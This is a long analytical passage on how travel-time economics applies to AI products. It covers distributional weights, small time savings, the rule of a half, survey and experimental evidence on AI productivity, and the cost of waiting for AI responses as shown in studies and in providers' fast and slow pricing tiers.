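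Distributional weights adjust for income directly by multiplying every gain and loss, in time or money, by how much a dollar is worth to the person affected. Suppose officials judge that a dollar is worth 2.5 times as much in the poorer town. The ten minutes then count for $5 in both towns, so the projects rank equally if general taxation pays for them. The $3 fare increase counts for $7.50 in the poorer town, which is more than the $5 benefit, so the analyst correctly rejects the project there. In the richer town, the increase counts for only $3, so the project goes ahead.

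Under these weights, a standard value of time is right only if the amount people would pay to save a minute rises with income exactly as fast as the usefulness of a dollar falls. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If that person would pay 27% more to save a minute, as the average elasticity implies, the minute gives them only about 63% as much utility as it gives the poorer person. Treating utility equally would then require valuing poorer people's minutes more highly.

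The weights are hard to choose because people's choices show how they trade time against money, but not whether a dollar matters more to one person than to another. Deciding that takes a moral judgment or some other evidence. One approach is to ask the public. *Toward the use of spatial equity values of time in appraisal* examines how much efficiency Dutch citizens would give up in a national transport plan for a fairer spread of time savings between places. Large weights also face the objection that cash would help more. If taxpayers must give up $1.50 to get an extra dollar to a poor household, a weight of 2.5 can justify transport projects that cost far more than providing the same benefit in cash.

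The analyst must also know who ends up with the benefit. If landlords in the poorer town raise rents because the trains are faster, the weight of 2.5 is applied to a gain that goes to them instead of the people it was meant for. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) presents research on this problem and reviews the department's own weighting method. An earlier think piece for the department, *DfT audit distributional weight analysis think piece*, notes that the Treasury's Green Book tells analysts who use weights to show the unweighted results too.

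Distributional weights are the best justified of the three approaches when taxpayers fund a project, because they treat time and money consistently and make the moral judgment explicit. When users pay, their own willingness to pay has to be the test of whether they benefit. A standard value is a reasonable shortcut only where income explains most of the differences in how people value their time and nobody pays extra for the time saved.

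### The weights inside an average

Anyone who reports an average over users has already made a choice of this kind. Suppose an AI service has 10 heavy users, who each send 90 requests a day, and 100 light users, who each send one. A change to the system makes each answer one second faster for the heavy users and five seconds slower for the light users. The service is now 0.4 seconds faster when averaged over requests, but about 4.5 seconds slower when averaged over users.

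Both figures are correct. The first counts every second equally, which gives a heavy user 90 times the influence of a light one. The other counts every user equally, so saving a second on each of a heavy user's 90 requests matters no more than saving a second on a light user's only request. If the company instead weights users by what they pay, a few corporate customers can outweigh everyone on the free plan, just as the richer town outbid the poorer one. Training a system to reduce any of these averages also trains it to favour some users' time over others', even if the engineer chose the average only because the logging software reported it by default.

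## Do many small time savings add up to a real gain?

In British transport appraisal, analysts value every minute at the same rate however little time each person saves, so one minute saved by sixty people counts for as much as an hour saved by one. The Brussels metro calculation used the same method for savings of 16.5 seconds a trip. Some critics doubt that anyone can benefit from saving so little time. Others argue that faster transport saves no time in the long run, because people use it to travel farther. Developers of AI products face both objections when they add up the minutes their users save and report the total in hours.

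### Can anyone use a spare minute?

*Size and sign of time savings* (Bates and Whelan, 2001) describes two old objections to a constant value per minute saved: small amounts of time are less useful than large ones, and travellers may not notice small savings. According to Oxera (2018), critics think a much better train service for fewer people is worth more than a tiny saving for everyone on a busy road. This argument appeals to environmental campaigners, who believe the present method favours roads over public transport.

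Mackie and colleagues reject the argument that small time savings don't count if travellers don't notice them. Someone who shops at a slightly cheaper supermarket is better off even if she never compares prices. Safety schemes reduce small risks that hardly anyone perceives, and nobody concludes that their benefits are unreal.

There is little reason to think that the relief of travelling for one minute less depends on how many minutes a project saves. It is harder to say whether people can use that minute for something else. Fowkes answers with the example of a farm that sells eggs only in boxes of six. An extra egg is usually worth nothing that day, but one day in six it completes a box and is worth six eggs, so on average it is worth one egg.

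Time can work in the same way. Suppose a commuter's only worthwhile use of spare time is to read a magazine article, which takes five minutes. She already has some idle time each day, equally likely to be any length from zero to five minutes. Saving one minute gives her enough time to read the article on one extra day in five. She gains five useful minutes on that day, which averages to one minute a day.

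The argument fails if the idle time is always the same length. A worker who reaches the factory two minutes before every shift gains nothing useful by arriving a minute earlier. Mackie and colleagues accept that such cases exist but consider them unusual, because people rearrange their routines over time and their circumstances change.

Fowkes also points out that a lower value for small savings would make the result depend on how officials group projects. Suppose improving the road from A to B saves four minutes, improving the road from B to C saves another four, and savings below five minutes count for nothing. Each project would be worth nothing if assessed alone, but if the two were assessed together, the eight minutes saved by every driver from A to C would count. Someone driving the road 50 years later will care how long the trip takes, but won't know or care whether it was shortened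 in one step or two. Critics also disagree about what counts as small, since some mean five minutes and others five seconds.

Mackie and colleagues argue that errors in forecasting small time savings largely cancel when many savings are added up. Suppose 10,000 trips are each forecast to save one second, and each forecast could easily be a second out. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of one second, the total has a standard deviation of 100 seconds, or 1%. Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. If a traffic model overestimates every driver's saving by half a second, the total is 5,000 seconds too high, and adding more drivers will not correct it.

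Austroads (2011) reports that Australia and New Zealand do not treat small time savings differently from large ones, whereas Fowkes describes a lower value for small savings as official policy in Germany. The assumption that every unit of time saved has the same value also has a practical origin. The economist Bruzelius concluded in 1978 that the available data and statistical methods left researchers no feasible alternative (cited in McKnight, 1982, *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Public Sector Evaluation*).

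### Why surveys give small savings a lower value

When researchers ask people to choose between trips, people usually value small time savings less per minute than large ones. De Borger and Fosgerau (2008), in *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, suggest that this reflects how people respond to changes and would happen even if every minute were equally useful to them.

Their explanation comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of reference-dependent preferences, in which people judge options as gains or losses from a familiar starting point. In this theory, people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, which is called loss aversion. Each further dollar or minute of change also matters less to them than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity.

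De Borger and Fosgerau tested the theory on 16,559 choices by 2,131 Danish car drivers. Each survey question was based on a recent trip, and the time differences ranged from 3 to 60 minutes. The median driver would pay 8.7 Danish crowns an hour for a faster trip but wanted 38.4 crowns an hour to accept a slower one. Choices between saving time and saving money gave a value of 14.6 crowns an hour, and choices between losing time and losing money gave 24.9. The theory predicts this order, and in the simplest version of the model, all four figures come from a single underlying value of about 19 crowns an hour.

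Loss aversion explains the gap between paying and being paid, and diminishing sensitivity explains the effect of size. The Danish drivers' sensitivity faded faster for money than for time. In the model, the payment that a driver would just accept for a faster trip grows with the time saved raised to the power 1/0.70, or about 1.43:

payment = k × minutes^1.43

Here k is a constant that differs between drivers. If a driver would pay $3.00 to save ten minutes, she would pay $1.11 to save five and $8.08 to save twenty. Her value of time appears to rise from 22 to 30 to 40 cents a minute because each dollar of a small toll is more noticeable than each dollar of a large one, but the underlying value in the model stays the same.

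The Danish questions could show only that sensitivity faded faster for money than for time, not how much it faded for each. Hjorth and Fosgerau (2012) separated the two in *Using prospect theory to investigate the low marginal value of travel time*, using a Norwegian survey that included choices in which both trips were faster or both were slower than usual. They analysed five kinds of trip, and their largest sample was 3,019 people who had driven less than 100 kilometres. Responses to time were roughly proportional to the minutes involved, while responses to money mostly levelled off as the sums grew. The estimates imply that doubling a time saving raises its value per minute by 12% for short car trips and 26% for long ones, compared with 35% in Denmark. They conclude only that prospect theory remains a possible explanation, since the data could have refuted it and did not.

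If the theory is right, the survey answers are a poor reason to discount small savings in appraisal. They reflect how people react to a change from their usual trip, but after a new road opens, the faster trip soon becomes the usual one. Fowkes makes a similar case against valuing losses more highly than gains. Someone who loses €100 and then gets it back is where she started, so an appraisal that recorded a net loss would be wrong.

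Even so, officials who use a constant value must decide which survey answers to base it on. For the driver above, surveys could support 22, 30 or 40 cents a minute, depending on the time savings they offered. Daly, Tsang and Rohr (2013), in *The Value of Small Time Savings for Non-Business Travel*, reviewed the policies of eleven governments and the history of these surveys, and found a strong case for returning to evidence from real choices.

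### Do people keep the time they save?

The second dispute began with the observation that British governments had spent about £100 billion on roads in 20 years, largely to save time, yet people spent as long travelling as before. Metz (2008), in *The Myth of Travel Time Saving*, reported that the average person in Britain travelled for 385 hours a year, or just over an hour a day. This had changed little in 30 years, although car ownership had more than doubled and the average distance travelled had risen by 60%. Studies from other countries also found averages of about an hour a day.

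Metz concluded that people use faster transport to reach more distant jobs, shops and homes. On this view, time savings are temporary and have no value in the long run. The lasting benefit is access to more places, but each additional choice adds less. A fifth supermarket within reach, for example, adds much less than a second. In *A comment on ‘The Myth of Travel Time Saving’* (2008), Lyons, who had refereed Metz's paper, praised it for challenging orthodox thinking.

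The extra travel can also offset much of the safety gain from new roads. A study of nine new urban roads, which Metz cites, found that they reduced the accident rate by an average of 18% but increased traffic by 16%. Combining the two changes gives only about 5% fewer accidents.

However, a constant average travel time does not prove that roads save no time, because many other things affect how long people travel. In *Valuing Transport Investments based on Travel Time Savings*, a reply to a later version of the argument, Mackie, Batley and Worsley (2018) mention the growth of foreign holidays and online shopping. They also cite evidence that time spent travelling had recently fallen.

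Their main reply is that the method works whether or not people keep the time. Someone who buys an electric hedge trimmer and spends part of the saved time trimming another hedge has still benefited from it. Drivers who could have kept the ten minutes they saved but chose a better shop farther away presumably preferred the shop, so the time saving is a proxy for what they gained. Valuing the destinations directly would require knowing how the gain is divided among travellers, landlords, employers and customers. Adding a rise in land values to the time savings could count the same benefit twice.

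### The rule of a half

Economists value new trips with the rule of a half. Mackie, Nellthorp and Laird (2005), in *Treatment of Induced Traffic*, a guidance note for the World Bank, give the formula:

benefit = ½ × (C₀ − C₁) × (T₀ + T₁)

C₀ and C₁ are the full cost of a trip before and after the improvement, including the value of the traveller's time. T₀ and T₁ are the numbers of trips.

Suppose a drive to a large shopping centre takes 30 minutes, and a better road cuts it to 24. At $20 an hour, the time cost per trip falls from $10 to $8. Trips rise from 1,000 to 1,250 a day, because some people who used to shop nearer home now drive to the centre. The benefit is ½ × $2 × 2,250 = $2,250 a day.

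The 1,000 existing trips account for $2,000 of this, or $2 each. The other 250 drivers think the trip is worth at least $8 but less than $10, so each gains between nothing and $2. If their valuations are evenly spread, the average gain is $1, which adds $250.

Drivers spent 500 hours a day on this route before the improvement (1,000 × 30 minutes) and still spend 500 hours afterwards (1,250 × 24 minutes). A survey of total travel time would find no saving, as Metz did, although drivers are $2,250 a day better off.

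The calculation depends on forecasting the new traffic correctly. If the analyst had ignored the new drivers, she would not have expected them to slow everyone down and would have predicted a 22-minute drive. She would then have valued the road at about $2,667 a day, which is too high even though it leaves out the new drivers' gains. The rule also counts only the travellers' own benefits, so she would have to subtract the harm from accidents and pollution caused by the extra driving. Metz's evidence matters most here, because an analyst who ignores longer trips will underestimate this harm.

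It is reasonable to assume that valuations are evenly spread when changes are modest. ATAP's *Estimate user benefits*, Australia's official guidance, expresses this assumption as a straight demand curve. When costs fall by more than 25%, the World Bank note advises analysts to estimate demand at several costs between the old and the new. The rule also does not work for a completely new service, which has no earlier cost to compare.

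### What has happened to the hours saved by AI?

Much of the evidence on time saved by AI comes from workers' own estimates. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) used a national survey of American workers from November 2024. Those who used generative AI said it had saved them 5.4% of their working hours in the previous week, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%.

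People can misjudge such savings badly. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment that randomly determined whether 16 experienced software developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Afterwards, the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when they could use it. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to their present effect. The misjudgement still matters for any total based on users' estimates, because an error that most users share does not cancel out when a company adds up their answers.

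Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, to official records of their pay and hours. In the surveys, from late 2023 and 2024, chatbot users reported average time savings of about 3%. The researchers compared workers who adopted AI chatbots with those who did not, before and after the chatbots appeared. They found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

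The time saved may still have been valuable. An employee with a fixed contract who finishes a task early still stays until five o'clock, and may spend the time on other work. Her employer then benefits, while her pay stays the same. Records of pay and hours can show whether workers received the gain, but they cannot rule out a gain to employers.

Output is a more direct test, and programmers leave detailed records of theirs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not unusually faulty, but weaker evidence that they were valuable, because the developers were under orders to produce more. Their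 coworkers also had twice as many changes to review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages describe the same developers, coding activity per release more than doubled. A company that valued the gain by the amount of code written would therefore greatly overestimate how much more software reached its users.

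### When hours multiplied by a wage are a fair estimate

Suppose an analyst writes 20 reports a month, each taking four hours. With AI, a report takes three hours and she writes 28. Her time costs her employer $50 an hour, so the cost of a report falls from $200 to $150. There are several ways to calculate the monthly gain:

| Method | Hours saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One hour on each of the 28 reports | 28 | $1,400 |
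| One hour on each of the original 20 | 20 | $1,000 |
| Rule of a half | not applicable | $1,200 |
| Change in total hours spent on reports | −4 | −$200 |

An AI company would probably advertise the first figure, which is too high because the employer did not think the eight extra reports were worth $200 each. The second figure leaves those reports out. The rule of a half gives the best estimate if the employer chose to order them once they cost $150. But if she wrote them only to meet a quota and nobody reads them, the employer has gained $1,000 on the original reports and wasted $1,200 on the others, for a net loss of $200.

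Multiplying the hours saved by a wage is most reliable when the amount of work stays about the same, someone has timed the work with and without AI, and the employee can use the freed time for something equally valuable. A payroll department that still checks 5,000 payslips a month, but in fewer hours, and moves the staff to other necessary work comes close to meeting these conditions. The wage should include the employer's other labor costs, as it does when valuing business travel.

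Savings of a few seconds or minutes can count in full if employees can rearrange their work. They count for much less when the next step has a fixed time. If a committee meets on Thursday, finishing its briefing paper at three o'clock on Wednesday instead of four does not bring the decision forward, so the saved hour is valuable only if the writer has something else to do with it.

The estimate is also too high if some of the work moves to someone else. Suppose a developer saves two hours by letting AI write a long change, and two colleagues each spend an extra 40 minutes checking it. The team has saved 40 minutes, but a record of the developer's time alone would show a saving of two hours.

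Hours saved can also understate the gain, particularly when AI enables work that nobody did before. Suppose the analyst's eight extra reports are worth $500 each, but her employer could not previously find anyone to write them. After subtracting the cost of her time, each report adds $350, which brings the total gain to $3,800 a month. The rule of a half misses this because it assumes that the employer could have bought more reports at the old cost.

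AI often reduces the cost of a task by far more than 25%, so the rule of a half can also overstate the gain. Suppose a charity has never translated its leaflets because a translator would charge $2,000 and it would pay at most $300. An AI system now translates them for almost nothing. The charity saves no hours, because it never spent any on translation. Its gain would be about $1,000 under the rule of a half and $2,000 if measured by the translator's fee, but the actual gain is close to $300.

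## What does waiting for an AI system cost its users?

Waiting for an AI system makes people a little less likely to keep using it, but no published study has measured how much they would pay to avoid a minute of waiting. Researchers who need a figure multiply the time by an average wage. Companies that sell AI models now charge more for fast answers and less for slow ones, so their customers' choices also give some indication of what the time is worth. The resulting estimates differ widely, partly because some users watch the screen while others start a task and do something else.

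### What users do when answers are slow

Research on slow computers is almost as old as the economics of travel time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, trace it to 1968, when Miller proposed limits on how long a computer should take to reply in a conversation. Later studies found that delays frustrate people, slow their work and make them anxious. In controlled experiments published in 2004, Galletta and colleagues found that slower web pages worsened people's performance, attitudes and intentions.

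Much of this work measured satisfaction or intentions, while Chen and colleagues measured what chatbot users did next. Their data come mainly from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and see the answers side by side. Visitors can then vote for the better answer or ask both a follow-up question.

Chen and colleagues looked for delays caused by congestion. Comparing slow answers with fast ones would be misleading, because hard questions produce long answers and the strongest models often take longest. The researchers calculated how much longer each answer took than usual for that model and amount of text, then checked how slow the same model had been for other visitors that day. If it was slow for everyone else, a visitor's answer was probably slow for reasons unrelated to the question.

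The data cover 324,029 conversations between February 2025 and May 2026. The median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. The estimate that used only congestion was similar but much less precise. By this measure, a 10% longer wait reduces follow-up questions by about 0.7%, compared with the 0.43% fall in ride requests at Lyft.

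Nearly all of the loss came from the longest waits. Chen and colleagues ranked conversations by how slow they were for their type and divided them into ten equal groups. The follow-up rate barely changed across the fastest eight groups, whose median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds. It was 0.9 points lower in the ninth group (median wait 55 seconds) and 3.6 points lower in the slowest (111 seconds). On this evidence, compar:IA would keep more visitors by shortening its two-minute waits than by cutting 20-second waits to 10 seconds.

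The researchers found a different pattern in ordinary chatbot use. They studied 4,378,514 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a free website whose users agreed to share their conversations. Half the replies took six seconds or less. Slower replies again made people less likely to send another message, but most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the second-fastest tenth. The congestion estimate was clearly different from zero for the older GPT-3.5 models, but not for GPT-4-class models or for users in the United States.

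Users who ask fewer follow-up questions are not necessarily worse off, since some people stop because they have their answer. Congestion may also have affected visitors in other ways, since answers contained slightly less reasoning on busy days and a blocked server can make the whole website sluggish. Neither service charged its users, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much money would make up for a longer wait.

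### Why votes miss the delay

In compar:IA votes where both answers were streamed (shown on screen as the models wrote them), the slower answer did not win detectably more or less often. The congestion estimate for the effect of doubling the wait ranged from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

One reason is that a vote compares two answers, so it cannot register a delay that affects both. The logit formula for choosing between two roads makes this clear. Let V₁ and V₂ be the appeal of the two answers, and suppose that a shared delay makes each of them less appealing by d. The chance that the first answer wins is:

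P₁ = exp(V₁ − d) / [exp(V₁ − d) + exp(V₂ − d)] = exp(V₁) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂)]

A delay shared by both answers cancels out, so visitors would split their votes the same way whether both took ten seconds or ten minutes, although many would leave before the ten minutes were up. Shared delays are common because the website shows neither answer until both models have started writing. If one model spends a minute on reasoning before its first word, the website holds back the other model's answer too.

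Websites that rank models by such votes therefore give a model no credit for sparing users a wait that both answers share. But they reward longer answers, which take more time to produce. An answer twice as long as its rival won about ten percentage points more often.

Speed can even count against an answer. To save money, compar:IA began storing answers in March 2026. When a visitor asked a question that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one. The programmers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but a bug shortened the pauses. The median replay took 0.3 seconds to appear in full, compared with 4.3 seconds for a new answer.

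Replaying an answer, so that it appeared all at once, lowered its chance of winning a non-tied vote by 25.8 percentage points. Among 265 texts that received non-tied votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of the time when visitors watched it appear gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, so differences in wording do not explain the drop. Voters more often called the replayed version superficial or incorrect.

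A company that treated votes as a measure of welfare might conclude that it should slow its service down. Whether that would help anyone depends on why the replays lost. People may value an answer more when they can see work going into it. Buell and Norton found this in 2011 with simulated travel and dating websites, where users preferred a service that showed its search over one that gave the same results at once. If this explains the votes, slower text would improve only users' impression of the answer. But text that appears gradually may also be easier to follow, which would be a real benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest telling half of the readers that software sets the pace. If that weakened the effect, it would suggest that the impression of effort was influencing the votes.

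The replay result also comes from an unusual set of questions. The ten most common questions accounted for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed, and many were as simple as asking for the capital of France. Replays did not detectably change how often people asked a follow-up question.

A laboratory study by Tan and colleagues (2026), which Chen and colleagues discuss, delayed only the first word of each answer. People who waited 9 or 20 seconds for it rated the answers as more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did. This does not contradict the compar:IA result, because congestion there slowed the whole answer. But together the two results mean that a single figure for response time leaves out differences that users notice.

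### Charging the wait at a wage

Many models now have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they think before and between actions. More effort often solves more problems, but it costs more and takes longer. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, add the cost of waiting to the bill with this formula:

full cost = AI bill + w × N / (3,600 × r)

The model writes N tokens, including its hidden reasoning, at r tokens per second, so the wait is N/r seconds. Dividing by 3,600 converts this to hours. The hourly value of time, w, is $33.54, the mean wage across all American occupations.

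Their clearest example uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of programming tasks that it solved at every effort level. At the highest level they tested, the average bill was $1.24 a task. The user's time, a wait of about six minutes, added $3.38, for a total of $4.62. In their comparisons of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, waiting made up 58% to 98% of the full cost.

The lowest effort level with reasoning switched on solved all of these tasks for 27 cents each, so the extra spending did not improve the success rate. Sun and colleagues therefore tested a rule that starts with the lowest effort and switches to the highest only if the result fails a check. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, this rule cost 8.2% more than always using the highest effort when only the AI bill was counted, but 5.1% less when the user's time was included.

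Switching reasoning off did not reliably save time or money either. On tasks it could solve at every setting, Luna averaged 21.5 calls to the model without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. A company that monitored the response time of each call could easily miss this, because each call might be quick while the whole task took longer.

The $4.62 total depends on what an hour of the user's time is worth and whether the user loses all of the waiting time. At half the mean wage, which is roughly what commuters pay to save time, the cost of waiting falls to $1.69 and the total to $2.93. That rate may suit someone using the agent for a hobby. For someone at work, even the full mean wage could be too low, because it leaves out the employer's other labour costs and many users earn more than average. At the mean wage for software developers, $71.20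 an hour, the total would be about $8.40.

The formula also treats the user as unable to do anything else until the model stops writing. If she can get three quarters as much done while she waits, she loses only a quarter of the time. At the mean wage, the total is then about $2.10, less than half the original estimate. However, Sun and colleagues cite research which found that interruptions increase stress and that switching tasks can harm later performance, and their formula includes neither effect. It also leaves out queues and the time that the agent's tools take to run. If the user can't do anything else during those delays, the true cost is higher.

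These assumptions affect some of the paper's conclusions more than others. Valuing time at the developers' wage hardly changes the median saving from the step-up rule, from 11.6% to 11.5%. But the conclusion that users' time is the largest part of the cost depends on the assumption that users can't do anything else while they wait. In the example above, waiting falls from 73% of the total cost to about 40% if the user can do other things.

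Five of the six authors list an affiliation with Together AI, a company that sells access to AI models, and the sixth did the work as an intern there. The company could benefit if customers thought waiting was expensive and paid for faster service, but the paper's main advice is to buy less reasoning, which would reduce sales.

### What prices reveal

Model providers now charge more for faster service, as roads with toll lanes do. OpenAI's *Pricing* page from September 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens for standard service, $100 for Fast mode, and $25 for either of the slower services, Batch and Flex. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same ratios, at $20, $40 and $10. Google's *Flex inference* documentation describes similar choices for its Gemini models.

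OpenAI also has an even faster service, Ultrafast. *Ultrafast mode preview*, an announcement on OpenAI's forum, reports speeds of up to 14 times the standard for GPT-5.6 Sol, and CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists Ultrafast at six times the standard price. Anthropic kept the standard price of Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 per million output tokens, according to the launch post quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, so its fast mode costs exactly twice the standard price.

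| Service | Price compared with standard | Advertised speed or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google Batch | half | up to 24 hours |
| Google Flex | half | target of 1 to 15 minutes |
| Google Priority | 1.75 to 2 times | seconds |
| Anthropic fast mode, Opus 4.8 | 2 times | up to 2.5 times faster |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 times | up to 2.5 times faster |
| OpenAI Ultrafast | 6 times | up to 14 times faster |

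As in the earlier fast-mode example, someone who buys the faster option values her time at no less than the extra price divided by the time saved, and someone who refuses it values her time at no more than that.

Fast mode doubles the price of the $1.24 programming task from Sun and colleagues to $2.48 and, at its full advertised speed, cuts the six-minute wait to about two minutes and 25 seconds. The customer pays an extra $1.24 to save 3.6 minutes, or about $20.50 an hour. For someone who values her time at the mean wage, fast mode is worth buying because it lowers her full cost from $4.62 to $3.83. If she values her time at half that wage, it is not worth buying because it raises her full cost from $2.93 to $3.16.

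Offering a third speed would narrow the range. If Ultrafast runs the task 14 times as fast for six times the standard price, it costs $4.96 more than Fast mode and saves about two more minutes, which works out to about $150 per hour saved. A customer who picked Fast mode from the three would value her time at $20.50 to $150 an hour. That range is still wide, but more speeds at different prices would narrow it further.

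The price of each hour saved also depends on the task. The announcement puts Ultrafast's top speed at 750 tokens a second, which implies a standard speed of about 54. A 10,000-token answer to a very short question then takes 187 seconds on the standard service and 75 seconds in Fast mode. The extra output charge is 20 cents, so each hour saved costs about $6.40. The programming task costs more per hour saved because the agent reads a lot, and Fast mode doubles the price of reading as well as writing. According to Anthropic's documentation, its own fast mode mainly speeds up writing the answer, not the time before the first word.

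The price of saved time varies, as it does on State Route 91, and this variation could help economists separate the effect of time from the effect of cost. However, customers with long documents may be in more or less of a hurry than those with short questions.

### What the limits leave out

These limits are less certain than they look. Advertised speeds are maximums, and if Fast mode made the programming task only 1.5 times as fast, saving an hour would cost about $37 instead of $20.50. Many customers may also not know that the option exists, in which case their not buying it is little evidence of how much they value their time.

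Faster services also tend to be more reliable. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises a more consistent speed even at busy times, so some customers may be paying for consistency rather than a shorter average wait. Google gives the same discount for Flex as for Batch, although it aims to answer Flex requests within 15 minutes and Batch requests may take a day. However, Flex runs on spare capacity, and Google can drop its requests when demand is high. An analyst would need something like the reliability ratio from transport economics to separate speed from reliability.

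Batch prices show most clearly that waiting for a result differs from spending time. The batch discount halves the $1.24 bill, saving the customer 62 cents in return for a delay of up to 24 hours, or less than three cents per hour of the maximum delay. She may accept this and still value her time at $50 an hour, because she does not have to sit at her desk waiting. Her choice shows how much she wants the result sooner, which equals the value of her time only if she can do nothing else in the meantime.

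The person who pays may also not be the person who waits, because these prices are mostly for businesses that build their own products on the models. If a company that runs a customer-service chatbot declines Fast mode, it has judged that faster answers would not bring in enough extra revenue to cover the higher price. Its customers might have been willing to pay more than that extra revenue to wait less.

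Prices also depend on the provider's costs. *PolyServe* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that processing more requests together on a server spreads the work of loading the model's weights across them. In one of its examples, a server can handle about 150 requests together if each token may take 40 milliseconds. Requiring 20 milliseconds cuts this to about 50 and raises the cost by nearly half. Better hardware could therefore make speed cheaper even if users disliked waiting as much as before.

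### Sorting customers by how much they mind waiting

A seller can use different speeds to find out which customers are in a hurry without asking them. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, build a model of this in which the value of a request to a buyer is:

value = w × x^α × y^β × (Lmax − L)^γ

Here w is the buyer's overall willingness to pay, and x and y are the numbers of tokens the model reads and writes. The exponents α and β set how much the value rises as x and y grow. L is the wait, and Lmax is the longest wait the buyer will tolerate, so the last term measures the time left before the deadline, when the answer becomes worthless. The exponent γ, which stood for the cost of lateness in the scheduling model, here measures how much the buyer cares about the remaining time.

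Suppose two buyers will each wait at most 60 seconds for an answer, and each values one that takes 40 seconds at $1. A faster service cuts the wait to 20 seconds, which doubles the time left before the deadline and multiplies the answer's value by 2^γ. The value rises to $1.07 for a patient buyer with γ = 0.1 and to $1.32 for a hurried buyer with γ = 0.4. If the faster service costs 20 cents more, only the hurried buyer will switch to it.

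McDougall and Sankaralingam prove that such prices exist whenever faster hardware improves the service more for hurried buyers than for patient ones. Using speed measurements for one model on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the faster B200, they found that this condition held in 83% of 105 cases. In their main example, offering both speeds earned the seller 26% to 66% more profit than offering only the more profitable one when buyers would tolerate waits of 30 to 100 seconds. When buyers would wait only ten seconds, offering both reduced profit by 20%. Offering both also usually reduced profit when requests were worth ten times as much, because nearly everyone then wanted the faster chip.

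This result concerns a monopolist's profit, and buyers could be worse off even when that profit is higher. The model also assumes that how rushed people are is unrelated to their overall willingness to pay, which McDougall and Sankaralingam acknowledge may be unrealistic. Most importantly for the value of time, they assumed the spread of γ across buyers instead of estimating it from people's choices. Sankaralingam works at Nvidia, which sells both chips.

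The shape of the formula matters too. With a deadline, a saved second is worth more the longer the wait already is. Cutting the wait from 50 seconds to 30 triples the margin, and raises the value to the hurried buyer by 55% instead of 32%. Li and Du (2025), in *JAUNT*, a method for choosing which online tools an AI system should use, make the opposite assumption:

loss from waiting = w₁ × ln(1 + L/L₀)

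L₀ is a reference wait that depends on the task, and w₁ is the user's sensitivity to delay. In this formula, each second of waiting adds less loss than the one before. When the wait equals L₀, an extra second adds half as much loss as it did at the start.

Chen and colleagues found some support for each shape. On compar:IA, people left mainly after very long waits, as they would if they had a deadline. On WildChat, where replies were much faster, most of the drop came early, as Li and Du's formula predicts. A developer who picks the wrong shape could spend money shortening waits that hardly bother anyone. Li and Du's formula is not evidence for either shape, because its sensitivities are also assumed. Li and Du score each simulated user from 1 to 10 by personality, giving an "emergency" user 10 and a "meticulous" one between 1 and 4. They note that a working system could estimate these scores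 from experiments.

### The missing experiment

No published study has randomly varied both the price and the delay of an AI service, as Lyft did with its rides. Chen and colleagues had good variation in delay but no prices. Providers publish their prices, but customers choose their own speed instead of being randomly assigned one. Sun and colleagues took their value of time from wage statistics, which don't measure how users feel about waiting.

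An experiment could supply the missing figure. Suppose a company randomly changed the price and delay of its answers, and found that a 10% longer wait reduced requests by 0.7% while a 10% higher price reduced them by 6%. If an answer normally cost ten cents and took half a minute, the value of time would be:

(0.7 / 6) × (10 cents / 0.5 minutes) = 2.3 cents a minute, or $1.40 an hour

The 0.7% is close to what Chen and colleagues found for follow-up questions, but the other numbers are invented. If a 10% price rise reduced requests by only 1%, the same formula would give $8.40 an hour.

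Providers may already have useful evidence in their purchase records. According to Willison, when Anthropic introduced its fast mode in February 2026, it halved the price until the 16th of that month. The model and the promised speed stayed the same when the discount ended, so comparing purchases in the days before and after could show how sensitive customers were to the price. However, some early buyers were probably just trying out a new feature. A random discount would avoid that problem.

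The experiment would also need to record whether people stayed at the screen. A low average could mean that users place little value on their time, or that most of them had left to do something else. In the second case, a company that set its speeds by the average would make the service too slow for the people who could not leave.

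## What price do AI agents put on a person's time?

An AI agent that books trips or schedules appointments puts a price on its user's time whenever it chooses between a cheap option and a fast one. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight home and says nothing about money. A direct flight costs $240, and one that takes two hours longer costs $200. If the agent books the slower flight, it has implicitly valued those two hours at no more than $40, or $20 an hour. Researchers who have tested language models in this role report prices from less than €0.10 to more than €1,000 an hour, depending on the model, the wording and language of the request, and the user's country.

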